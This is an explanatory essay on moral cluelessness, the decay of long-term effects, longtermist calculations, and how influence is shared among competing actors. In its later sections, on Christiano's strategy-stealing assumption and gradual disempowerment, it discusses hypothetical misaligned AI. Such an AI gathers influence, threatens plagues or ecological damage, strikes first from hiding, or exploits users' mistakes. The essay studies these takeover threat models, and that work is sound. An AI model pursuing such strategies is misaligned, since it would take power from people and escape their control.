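Greaves accepts this conclusion about what will actually happen, but she argues that expected consequences can still guide our choices. Helping an old lady across the road could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but failing to help her could do so just as plausibly. We should give these two possibilities the same probability, so they cancel exactly in expectation. In the example above, the 10,000 later events have an expected value of zero, so helping the stranger is still worth one expected life.

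Lenman objects that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour might put the chance of its being red at a half, because it is either red or not, or at a tenth, because it could be any of ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. People still give equal odds to heads and tails for an unexamined coin, despite such puzzles, and the statistics of medical trials often start from a similar assumption. The road-crossing stories come in matching pairs, like the two sides of the coin. Without some form of indifference, we could not criticise a person who was 90% sure, for no reason, that helping old ladies produces dictators.

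Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, notes that cluelessness may threaten moral theories other than consequentialism. MacAskill and Mogensen think the problem is worse for people who hold that harming someone is harder to justify than failing to benefit someone. They imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Whoever rolls them gets a dollar, but a high roll kills someone and a low one saves a life. Most people with such views would refuse to roll. Yet driving to the supermarket also causes some deaths and prevents others, so these people should apparently stay at home and do as little as possible.

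MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd. One could reply that the trip doesn't raise anyone's risk of dying, as far as anyone can tell, but that would seem to permit rolling the dice as well. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a similar reply and reject it. They propose to avoid the conclusion by deliberately aiming to improve the very long-term future, where the expected benefits might outweigh the harms. That would make morality far more demanding than most people think it is.

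### When the reasons point both ways

Greaves thinks a different kind of case is much harder. Sometimes we have reasons to expect an act's wider consequences to be good and other reasons to expect them to be bad, and we don't know how to weigh these reasons against each other. She calls this complex cluelessness.

Her example is a charity that gives away bednets to protect people from malaria. Its evaluators mainly count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because the children live longer, have children of their own, and affect how many babies other parents decide to have. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good or bad. Another worry, from the political scientist Emily Clough, is that outside funding for clinics may make governments less likely to provide good health care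 and citizens less likely to demand it.

These arguments don't come in matching pairs. The case that the world is overpopulated draws on different evidence from the case that it is underpopulated, so our failure to settle the question gives us no reason to put the odds at exactly 50–50. This matters when the indirect effects are large. Say the direct benefit of a donation is worth 1 unit, and the indirect effects are worth either +5 or −5. If q is the probability that they are good, then

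expected value = 1 + 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 4.

The donation does good in expectation only if q is above 0.4. If a donor can say only that q is between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected value could be anywhere from −1 to +3.

Some philosophers would tell the donor to settle on a single probability and act on it, and Greaves allows that they may be right. She also considers the view that a rational person should keep the whole range of probabilities in mind. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so the donor may either give or keep the money. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range, so both giving and keeping the money are wrong. This rule seems too strict to be useful, since the donor has to do one or the other.

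*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The line can be hard to draw, since someone who thinks for long enough about an old lady crossing the road might find weak reasons to expect one sort of indirect effect more than another. But research can also make a complex case simpler. The economist David Roodman, whose work Greaves cites, reviewed the evidence on child deaths and birth rates and concluded that in much of the world parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children, so saving lives hardly changes population size. If he is right, one of the arguments about bednets matters less than it seemed to.

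The two kinds of cluelessness affect influence differently. Changes in who exists add the same expected amount to every option, so they don't change how far a considered choice beats a random one. The driver's trip may have enormous effects of this kind, but they give the driver no influence. In the bednet case, someone who wants the whole future to go better may have no idea whether donating is better than deciding by coin toss, but a donor who only wants fewer children to die of malaria still has plenty of influence. Votes and purchases also have expected effects on narrower aims like this. A shopper can predict that fewer people buying chicken means fewer chickens, even without knowing how this will affect the 23rd century.

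### How long an effect lasts

An effect may point in a clear direction and still disappear after a few years. If something undoes it at a constant rate r a year, the chance that it survives for t years is

P(survives t years) = e^(−rt),

and it lasts 1/r years on average. At 1% a year, an effect lasts 100 years on average, but half of all such effects have gone after 69 years, and only 0.7% survive for 500.

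An action can stop making a difference even though the change it caused remains in place. If Britain would have abolished the slave trade ten years later without the Quakers, their effect on whether the trade was legal lasted only ten years, although the ban remained. The rate r therefore has to include both the risk that someone reverses a change and the chance that it would have happened anyway.

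Foresight decays too. Suppose the chance of correctly judging which option is better for people t years from now falls from certainty towards a coin toss, as ½ + ½e^(−kt). Ann's influence on the committee fell to a fifth when her judgement was right only 60% of the time, and the same reasoning gives

influence after t years = initial influence × e^(−(r + k)t).

If an effect has a 1% chance of ending each year and weakens by 4% a year while it lasts, it has a 61% chance of surviving for 50 years, but its expected influence after 50 years is only 8% of what it was at the start.

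The true value of k may well be higher. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell within about five years to only somewhat better than chance. No comparable collection exists for forecasts more than a century ahead. Tarsney thinks ignorance limits people more than lack of power does. An ordinary person who knew the probable consequences of every possible act could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

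The average also depends heavily on a few effects that last for an extremely long time. Suppose an effect has a 99.9% chance of being the ordinary kind, which lasts 100 years on average, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a million years. Its expected duration is

0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,100 years.

The 0.1% chance that an effect is the durable kind adds 1,000 years to its expected duration, about 91% of the total, although the effect will most likely be gone within a century. If it survives for 500 years, the probability that it is the durable kind rises to about 13%. Customs that have lasted for centuries are therefore probably more durable than new ones, so they are a poor guide to how long a new one will last.

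### Tarsney's model and very small chances

Longtermists hold that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts might affect the very distant future. Tarsney tests this view by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would end human civilisation, for example through research on pandemics.

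To estimate how much $1 million could reduce the risk, Tarsney assumes that if humanity spent all its working time for the next thousand years on its own survival, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. That is about 10¹⁶ hours of work, and $1 million buys about 20,000 of them. If every hour contributes equally, the grant raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, but uses it to test longtermism under unfavorable assumptions.

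The grant goes on mattering until some later event wipes out the difference it made. Another catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might arise where humanity had died out. If these events happen at a combined rate of r a year and humanity stays on Earth, then

value of the grant ≈ p × v/r,

where p is the change in the chance of survival and v is the value of civilisation for one year. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life, roughly what the world's population enjoys now. In his other model, humanity spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of inhabited stars grows roughly with the cube of time.

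| Rate at which later events undo the difference | Value if humanity stays on Earth (health programme = 1) | Value if humanity settles other stars (health programme = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1 million a year | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million a year | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

At a rate of 1% a year, the health programme is worth about 800,000 times as much as the survival grant in either model. The survival grant does better only when the rate is below about 1 in 7,400 a year if humanity settles other stars, or below about 1 in 80 million a year if it stays on Earth. These thresholds depend heavily on p and v. If the grant reduced the risk by one in 10 billion, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much value as it does today, even the Earth-bound threshold would rise to about 1 in 170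 a year.

Nobody knows the true rate, and Tarsney argues that relying on a single estimate is a mistake. Someone might be 99.9% sure that humanity will stay on Earth and the rate will be 1 in 10,000, but see a 0.1% chance that humanity will settle the stars and the rate will be 1 in a million. That small chance alone makes the survival grant worth 47,000 times as much as the health programme. The decision then depends almost entirely on a possibility that the person considers very unlikely.

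Tarsney calls such probabilities Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Critics call relying on them fanatical, because anyone who does will give up any certain benefit for even a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Tarsney doesn't claim to have answered the critics. He concludes that the case for longtermism may depend either on plausible but uncertain claims about the world or on accepting this kind of reasoning.

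The objection is much stronger against one of the two kinds of small chance in the calculation. The one-in-50-trillion chance that a particular grant makes the difference is like the chance of casting a decisive vote, since many contributors together may change the risk by a whole percentage point. The chance that humanity will settle the stars and remain safe for a million years doesn't add up across contributors in this way. If humanity won't do so, no such grant will produce the enormous benefit, however many people give. So a person can consistently vote because of a one-in-a-million chance and still refuse to stake everything on the chance of that future.

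### Two studies of effects that may have lasted for centuries

Economists have looked for lasting effects by comparing places today with the same places long ago. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined historical estimates of how many people each ethnic group lost to the slave trades with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 African countries. Respondents rated their trust in their relatives, neighbours and local council on a scale from 0 to 3.

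People whose ancestors' groups lost more members to the slave trade trusted others less. A one-point rise in the logarithmic measure of slave exports, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with trust that was 0.16 points lower in neighbours and 0.13 points lower in relatives. Nunn and Wantchekon suggest that suspicion became a sensible habit when neighbours and even relatives might sell someone into slavery, and that parents passed this habit on. Because mistrustful groups might have sold more people in the first place, Nunn and Wantchekon also used distance from the coast to predict slave exports, which gave a larger estimated effect on trust.

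Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth looked back further in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them, while other towns left them alone. In a sample of 325 towns that had medieval Jewish communities, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely where there had been a massacre during the plague, and the Nazi share of the vote in 1928 was about one and a half times as high. If an effect had a 1% chance of disappearing each year, it would have a 0.3% chance of lasting that long.

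### Kelly's criticism and the replies

The economist Morgan Kelly argues that much of this evidence may be a geographic coincidence. Nearby places resemble each other, so a hundred neighbouring towns may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones. Many things also change steadily across a map, as income falls from northern to southern Italy, and any two of them will seem related.

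*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) uses simulations of 250 imaginary towns to show how geography can make unrelated things look connected. Each town was given a "historical" value and a "modern" one, which varied smoothly across the map but had nothing to do with each other. Researchers usually treat a relationship as statistically significant if its t statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is above about 2. Without a correction for geography, 38% of the simulations passed this test, when only about 5% should have. In 8% of them the t statistic was above 4, which would normally look like overwhelming evidence.

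They then retested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. With simple controls for region or for latitude and longitude, 11 of the 30 were no longer significant. With their full method, only two remained significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence*, an earlier analysis of 25 studies, found that basic checks for geographical trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

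These results don't show that the past has no lasting effects. Conley and Kelly insist that they are not trying to disprove any individual study, and that the effects of history could be anything from overwhelming to trivial. Their method usually divides the map into four large blocks, which provide so little independent information that it could easily miss a real effect. Controls for geography can also remove part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. The Atlantic slave trade took more people from some parts of Africa's coast than from the interior, so a control for location will absorb some of its effect on trust.

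Both original studies also contain evidence that their results are not purely an accident of geography. Nunn and Wantchekon found that the losses of a person's ethnic group mattered more than those of the place where the person now lived. Voigtländer and Voth compared towns with others nearby, and found that hatred of Jews had persisted less in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, as expected if parents and neighbours passed it on. These checks make it reasonable to believe that some effect lasted in both cases, but not to put much trust in its estimated size.

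Even if both findings are right, the people responsible had almost no control over the results. The men who sold captives in 1750 did not intend to make Africans distrust their neighbours in 2005, and the mobs of 1349 could not have foreseen the Nazi party.

Benjamin Franklin tried to benefit people two centuries later. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. The loans were to earn interest for 200 years, with part of the money to be spent on public works after the first 100. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. The money outlasted its original purpose, because the old system of apprenticeship declined in the 19th century and the funds' managers had to find other uses for it. Franklin had left the final sum to the two cities and their states to spend as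 they saw fit, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

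## Can an actor keep its share of influence when others compete for it?

Franklin's funds stayed useful after apprenticeships declined because their managers could find other uses for the money. The funds gave them what Paul Christiano (2019) calls flexible influence in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Land, a good reputation or a useful technology can also provide it. Flexible influence suits people who don't yet know what they want for the distant future, and he thinks humanity as a whole doesn't yet know.

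Other people are gathering influence too, and in the long run an actor's share matters more than the amount it has. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investor who has $100 and mistakenly gives half of it to a rival firm. If the rival triples its money every year while she only doubles hers, after ten years she has about $51,000, less than 2% of their combined wealth. She is about a thousand times richer but has lost nearly all her influence relative to the rival. To keep her half, she needs to grow her money as fast as the rival does.

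### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano asks whether people could keep their share of influence in competition with misaligned AI. His strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a strategy that would gain the group about as much flexible influence. On this assumption, if misaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and people have the other 99%, people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

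The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. This argument only requires that the strategy be available to both players, not that one watch or copy the other. Christiano likewise pictures a friendly AI finding good plans by the same methods as a hostile one, not by spying on it.

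He reasons that the very long run depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much influence people with different preferences have. We can hardly change what is possible, since that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring in more resources, but only slightly more, because our decisions might change the date by decades while the stars change over billions of years. So unless we cause our own extinction, we mainly affect how much influence different preferences have, which depends largely on the resources of the people who hold them. An AI that works for people can make the same investments as one that doesn't, with the profits going to those people.

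This reasoning assumes that groups eventually find the bargains that would benefit them all, which Christiano admits is not obvious. It therefore doesn't cover the evolutionary futures that worry Assadi. Christiano also accepts that some strategies work only for large groups. For example, people who prefer to do business with those who share their values gain more when there are many of them, so a minority can't match a majority that does this.

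Strategies that let an AI's share of influence grow are more dangerous than those that only use it up. If an AI with 10% of the world's resources turns them all into paperclips, people lose that 10% but keep the rest.

### What a large coalition can secure

The argument for 99% rests on a theorem by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. In her model, n players compete for shares of a prize. Each chooses an action from the same list, and an unknown fact about the world, x, may also affect their shares. If the actions are a₁, …, aₙ, player i receives the share sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ). No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1, so she calls this a unit-sum game. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else, so the rules favour no player.

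Her theorem concerns a coalition that knows how its rivals choose their actions, though not what they will actually choose. For any whole number k of at least 2,

if the coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever x is.

The proof treats all the rivals as one group of m players. They make up at most 1/k of the total, so the coalition has at least (k − 1) × m members. It forms k − 1 teams of m players each, and any members left over can act as they like. Each team then chooses its actions the same way the rivals do. If the rivals roll dice to decide, for example, each team rolls its own dice and follows the same rule.

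The rivals and the k − 1 teams are now k groups of equal size that behave alike, and the game is symmetric, so each has the same expected share, e. Since all the shares add up to 1, k × e is at most 1, so e is at most 1/k. The coalition gets everything the rivals don't. Its expected share is therefore 1 − e, which is at least (k − 1)/k.

With 100 players, the guarantee works out as follows.

| Coalition | Rivals | Teams the size of the rivals | Players left over | Share the coalition can secure |
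|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| 67 | 33 | 2 | 1 | two thirds |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 20 | half |

The coalition of 60 does badly because only 40 of its members can form a full copy of the rivals. The other 20 may contribute nothing.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that in some games no cleverer plan would do better. In a simple version, five players each choose red or blue, and those who pick the less common colour share the prize equally. Two of the players form a team and always choose one of each. The less common colour can have at most two players, and one of them is always from the team. The other three players therefore get at most half the prize, even if they see the team's choices before making their own.

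The same method works for larger groups. With 100 players and 34 colours, some colour must have no more than two players, because three for each colour would require 102. If a minority of 34 covers every colour, the other 66 players can get no more than half. But with a minority of 33 and 33 colours, the majority of 67 can put at least two of its own players on each colour and get two thirds. Growing from 66 to 67 members therefore raises the share the coalition can secure from a half to two thirds.

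The guarantee is much weaker than control. It holds only on average, so the coalition could still be unlucky, and it depends on knowing how the rivals decide. Taylor considered the worry that a small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. That asymmetry is less of a problem than it might be, because the coalition doesn't need one big secret plan, and each of its teams only has to coordinate among as many people as the rivals do.

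A more serious difficulty is that real actors are in different circumstances. A country without oil can't copy one that grows rich by pumping its own. Taylor therefore suggested treating each action as a way of turning one's circumstances into resources, but she admitted that it isn't obvious how to recognise and copy a rival's way of doing this.

### Why a small actor gets no guarantee

Taylor also proved that, in some symmetric games, a coalition with a bare majority can take almost everything. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most common number split the prize equally. A coalition of 51 secretly picks a number at random, and all its members name it. Each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing that number. If all 49 outsiders make the same guess, they take 49% of the prize in about one game in 1,000, so their expected combined share is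 about 0.05%. With more numbers to choose from, it would be smaller.

Any player in this game may name any number, so the rules treat everyone alike, but fair rules alone don't protect a minority. Similarly, Ann's vote would decide nothing if three of her colleagues always voted together. In Armstrong's game, however, two players out of five get at least half the prize. How a small actor fares depends on the details of the game, and being one of n equal players doesn't guarantee it any share of influence.

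A person could join a large coalition and benefit from its guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the coalition's total, not each member's share. The 20 left over in the coalition of 60 might have little to bargain with.

### Where matching a rival breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. Several arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. He considers AI alignment the most important. If every very capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who liked paperclips and useless for everyone else. Institutions could pose a similar problem if large organisations worked much better when they pursued goals that were easy to measure. He worries less about this because he thinks institutions are still considerably weaker than people.

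Persuasion can also favour some goals. It might be easier to convince people to make the universe as complex as possible than to convince them of anything subtle, and people with subtle values couldn't use the same method. Changes in values between generations have had a similar effect. A 16th-century nobleman with specific wishes for the 21st century had no good way to act on them, while one who wanted later generations to get what they wanted only had to avoid disaster. Christiano calls this the most obvious way in which the assumption has failed in the past. It doesn't trouble him much, because every generation, including ours, has its values only because earlier generations gave way.

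People are also easy to hurt. An AI that wants only paperclips could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems we depend on. Machines are vulnerable too, because they need power stations and factories. But an AI that serves whatever Maria wants has an extra weak point, because an enemy who can't defeat the AI may be able to change Maria's mind. She could protect herself by speaking to almost nobody, but most people would find that a great sacrifice.

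In Taylor's game the shares always add up to 1, so no player can destroy the prize. In the real world, a group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it received half. The other 99% couldn't make the same threat, because they want the world to survive. People who don't mind risking catastrophe can also use methods that careful people can't. Christiano doubts this recklessness matters much, since it seems easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, but he says technology could change this.

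One of his readers added that small groups have less reason to pay for everyone's safety. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 20 that would be shared in proportion to resources. A group with 99% of the resources saves itself a loss of 19.8 by paying for the precaution, but a group with 1% would save itself only 0.2, so it lets the others pay and spends its money on growing.

Some actors may coordinate better too. Two AIs with precisely stated goals might agree on a compromise between those goals and act as one from then on. People who don't yet know what they want can't easily do this, so they have to set up a way to govern their shared property. Christiano thinks existing ways of doing this are good enough to keep the disadvantage small. He also considers the possibility that civilisations like ours exist in simulations, but sees no particular reason why that would break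 the assumption.

The last failure on his list is that people spend most of what they have on other things. If a group has a share s of the world's resources and devotes a fraction a of them to the long-run future, while everyone else devotes a fraction b, then

the group's share of long-run influence = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

In Christiano's example, an AI has 1% of the resources and spends all of them on influencing the future, while people spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share of influence is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, which he rounds to 10%. He describes this as a one-time advantage, and a majority might take some of it back, for instance by taxing savers.

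He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough that people can act as if it were and then deal with the ways it could fail. One reviewer admired the essay but found its list of failures so convincing that they drew the opposite conclusion. I think the reviewer is closer to right about whether people will keep 99%, because nearly all the failures push in the same direction and some could happen together.

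An AI with 1% of the world's resources is a small actor, but it can use most of these failures to gain more than its share. Human groups can use some of them too. A religious order whose members live cheaply, agree with one another and save for centuries would have several of the AI's advantages. But an ordinary person is easy to hurt, changes her mind and has children to feed, so the failures mostly work against her.

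### The first shot

A commenter under Christiano's essay compared the assumption to a gunfight between two equally fast cowboys, one of whom plans to copy whatever the other does. By the time he sees that the other's strategy is to shoot first, it's too late to copy it. The commenter was mainly worried that a hidden group with perhaps 0.25% of the world's resources could have a weapon that kills nearly everyone at once, and that the rest of humanity wouldn't know it had an enemy.

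Another reader replied that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, not that copying is the right one, and that the second cowboy could also have shot first. This reader also pointed out that the essay discusses fragility and recklessness. The first commenter still thought that an essay on keeping 99% of the future should have opened with this danger.

The reply is logically correct but doesn't help much. People who want to share the world with others don't want to shoot first, and they can't shoot an enemy they haven't found. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the coalition knows how its rivals choose and that all players act at once.

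Christiano's better answer is that a large coalition can stop a minority without matching its strategy, for instance by inspecting laboratories and stockpiling vaccines. This works only if defence is strong enough and the coalition discovers the minority's plan in time.

### Wei Dai's objections

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who discussed the essay with its author, argued that a safe AI might be unable to match a dangerous one even with equal resources. Christiano's work aims at AI that serves its user's short-term preferences and lets the user correct it. As Wei Dai pointed out, such an AI will defer to its user even when the user is mistaken. A rival that plans centuries ahead has no such constraint and can exploit those mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which keeps the user from approving it.

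Christiano replied that a user could tell the AI to make her money and keep her in charge of it, or to gain flexible influence she could use later. He didn't have in mind instructions such as starting a car company. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment. He added that Christiano seemed to rely on the narrow kind to show that the AI was safe and the broad kind to show that it could compete.

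Christiano also argued that if a user expects the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful than hers, her AI should gather those instead. Wei Dai replied with the example of chess against a superhuman AI, where a player may know that her opponent is taking the better squares but can't do anything about it unless she hands every decision to an AI of her own. Christiano's argument works for money, whose value is easy to recognise. It works less well where only the AI can tell which resources matter, since the user must then trust its judgement and can correct very little. She might have to give up much of her say in how her AI gains influence in order to keep her share.

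Their other disagreements were smaller. Wei Dai thought it too glib to treat the AI's greater interest in the future as a one-time advantage, because humanity could lose much of the future's potential value by losing influence even once. Christiano agreed that he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the distant future. He added that people might also hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

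Wei Dai also suggested that the most effective strategy might involve great cruelty, such as running vast numbers of digital workers that suffer. People who could copy this strategy might refuse to and so fall behind. He observed that the "assumption" is really a goal, since the practical proposal is to make it true. If that proved too hard, it would be better to work on something else, such as getting governments to stop anyone from building misaligned AI. Christiano said he would be happy to have a separate name for the goal.

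### Trading with people who want different things

Taylor's players all want the same prize, so whatever one gains another loses. When people want different things, as they often do, a minority can do well without winning any contest. One way is moral trade, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *Moral Trade* (2015) as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side spends money better. Suppose Rebecca believes her campaign is twice as effective per dollar as Christopher's. To her, the two gifts are then equivalent to a net $500 for gun rights. She should accept the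 deal if she thinks a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to her campaign.

Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, describes such agreements as turning zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, into games that both can win. The deal is possible because the two sides disagree, even though disagreement usually keeps people apart.

Small parties already trade in this way. A party that holds the balance of power may support several government bills in return for the one policy its members care about most. Voters also traded in the 2000 American presidential election. Some Ralph Nader supporters in swing states preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, and websites let them swap votes with Gore supporters in safe states. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the election, and Nader still got a vote towards the 5% he needed for federal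 funding. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply the idea to the distant future. They imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional utopia and would be content with the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where it exists. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want.

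Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and the majority starts with 99% of each and the minority with 1%. The Milky Way accounts for 99.9% of what the majority wants, while the minority values all the galaxies equally.

| Agreement | How much of what it wants the majority gets | How much of what it wants the minority gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 99% | 1% |
| The minority swaps its 1% of the Milky Way for another 1% of the rest | 99.998% | 2% |
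| The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the rest | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Either agreement makes both sides better off, but the majority slightly prefers the first and the minority vastly prefers the second. Which one they reach depends on how they bargain. Trade guarantees only that the minority will do no worse than it would have without a deal, so its starting share still matters.

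Trust is the main practical obstacle. In another of Ord's examples, Paul becomes a vegetarian and Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty in return. Each has to trust that the other is keeping the bargain. Checking receipts, or putting down a deposit that a cheater would lose, can partly solve this. Each must also trust that the other wouldn't have done the same thing anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he would have given up meat next year. People might also take up habits that others dislike in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord doubts that this would do more harm than good, because people would stop making offers that backfired.

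Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very capable AI to help with some of this, by finding deals that people would have missed and writing contracts that nobody can break. But they expect little gain from trade between groups that each want as much of everything as possible and would use it in different ways. Being nearly in agreement doesn't help either. Two people who both value worship above all else but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

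A minority that cares about faraway things may also get better terms by bargaining early, before others become rich. Someone with a modest income might give up any claim to distant galaxies in exchange for a good house and a secure old age. Once very rich, the same person already has the house and may want the galaxies too.

### Bans and threats

A minority can trade for something only if the majority allows it. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could vote to ban things it doesn't particularly value but a minority values above all else. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could see these laws as a ban on the best things money can buy. If very few people hold power, a minority view may have nobody to bargain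 for it.

Threats are harder to deal with. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. In a moral trade, Bob might pay Alice to treat her animals better. But Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her his savings. Whether he pays or not, the world is worse by his values than it would be without Alice.

A threat is different from a refusal to cooperate. The island states in Paris could have withheld their consent, which would have left the other countries without an agreement, but they did not threaten to make the climate worse. Threats can give a small actor a lot of influence, but any other small actor can use them too. People who care about others' welfare are the easiest to threaten and probably the least willing to make threats.

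If people sometimes carry out their threats, the damage could outweigh the gains from trade. Suppose 95% of the world's resources go to things Bob values and 5% go to carrying out threats against him. Suppose also that, by his values, resources spent on threats do ten times as much harm as the same resources do good elsewhere. The harm then cancels 50 of the 95 units of good, leaving 45. If 10% went to threats, the harm would exceed the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think society should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices, but they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that could prevent them, or that it would last.

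Tobias Baumann has proposed a partial remedy for AI systems that bargain on someone's behalf. Bob's AI could adopt what he calls a surrogate goal, treating the destruction of some worthless object as just as bad as the animals' suffering. If destroying the object were easier than mistreating animals, Alice would threaten to destroy the object instead, and no animal would suffer if she carried out the threat. But Bob's AI would still give in as often as before, so Bob would lose just as much of his savings.

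## How does advanced AI weaken the influence people have through being needed?

Most people have little money or land to compete with, but employers need their work, and governments need their taxes and cooperation. Strikers use this need openly, but more often nobody has to threaten anything. An employer who treats people badly expects them to leave, and a government that impoverishes its workers expects to collect less tax.

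Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would lose much of this influence to advanced AI, meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. By gradual disempowerment they mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without any sudden takeover. They don't assume that AI systems plot together or disobey anyone. Even if every company and ministry had AI that followed its instructions, people as a whole could still end up with almost no say.

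### Votes and the need for workers

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep large institutions working more or less for their benefit. People do this explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly because institutions can't function without human labour and thought. People easily overlook this dependence because no society has ever been without it.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to grant a demand for better hospitals. Let c be what granting it would cost the government, v what the government expects to lose at the next election if it refuses, and w what it expects to lose through strikes, emigration and lower tax receipts. It has reason to give way if

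v + w > c.

If c is 10, v is 6 and w is 8, the government gives way, because v + w is 14. If AI then takes over three-quarters of the work, w might fall to 2. That would bring v + w down to 8, which is less than c, so the government would refuse, even though everyone still has a vote and cares about hospitals as much as before.

Elections also depend on implicit influence. A president who loses usually has to leave because soldiers, judges and officials would otherwise stop obeying. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers mutinied rather than go on shooting demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the gradual disempowerment argument but thinks it leaves out people's ability to rebel. He considers that ability more important than the link between paying taxes and having political influence, since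 plenty of Americans who pay no income tax still vote.

### Workers, taxpayers and audiences

People have influence in the economy because companies need them as workers and as buyers. A company whose AI does a job more cheaply than its staff has little reason to raise their pay or listen to their complaints. If it keeps them on out of loyalty, it may lose customers to rivals that don't.

People who live on wages lose influence as buyers when wages fall. Suppose an economy produces goods worth $100 a year, and households that live on wages buy $60 worth. If AI raises output to $1,000 but wages fall to $20, these households' share of purchases drops from 60% to 2%. A dollar spent on chicken still has much the same effect on the number of chickens raised, but these households have far fewer dollars than the companies and wealthy owners who bid against them for land and electricity.

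Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If most tax revenue came from companies that run on AI, a fall in workers' incomes would hardly affect the budget. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI may matter even more. When a policy takes thousands of people to carry out, each of them can object, delay or tell a journalist, and a government that expects such trouble may drop the policy. If AI officials carried out every order, the government would have much less to fear.

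People influence culture both by making it and by being its audience. Writers, teachers and parents decide what to pass on, and they tend to drop ideas that make their own lives worse. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will produce most of what people read and watch, and even provide much of their companionship. Material that holds people's attention could then spread whether or not it was good for them.

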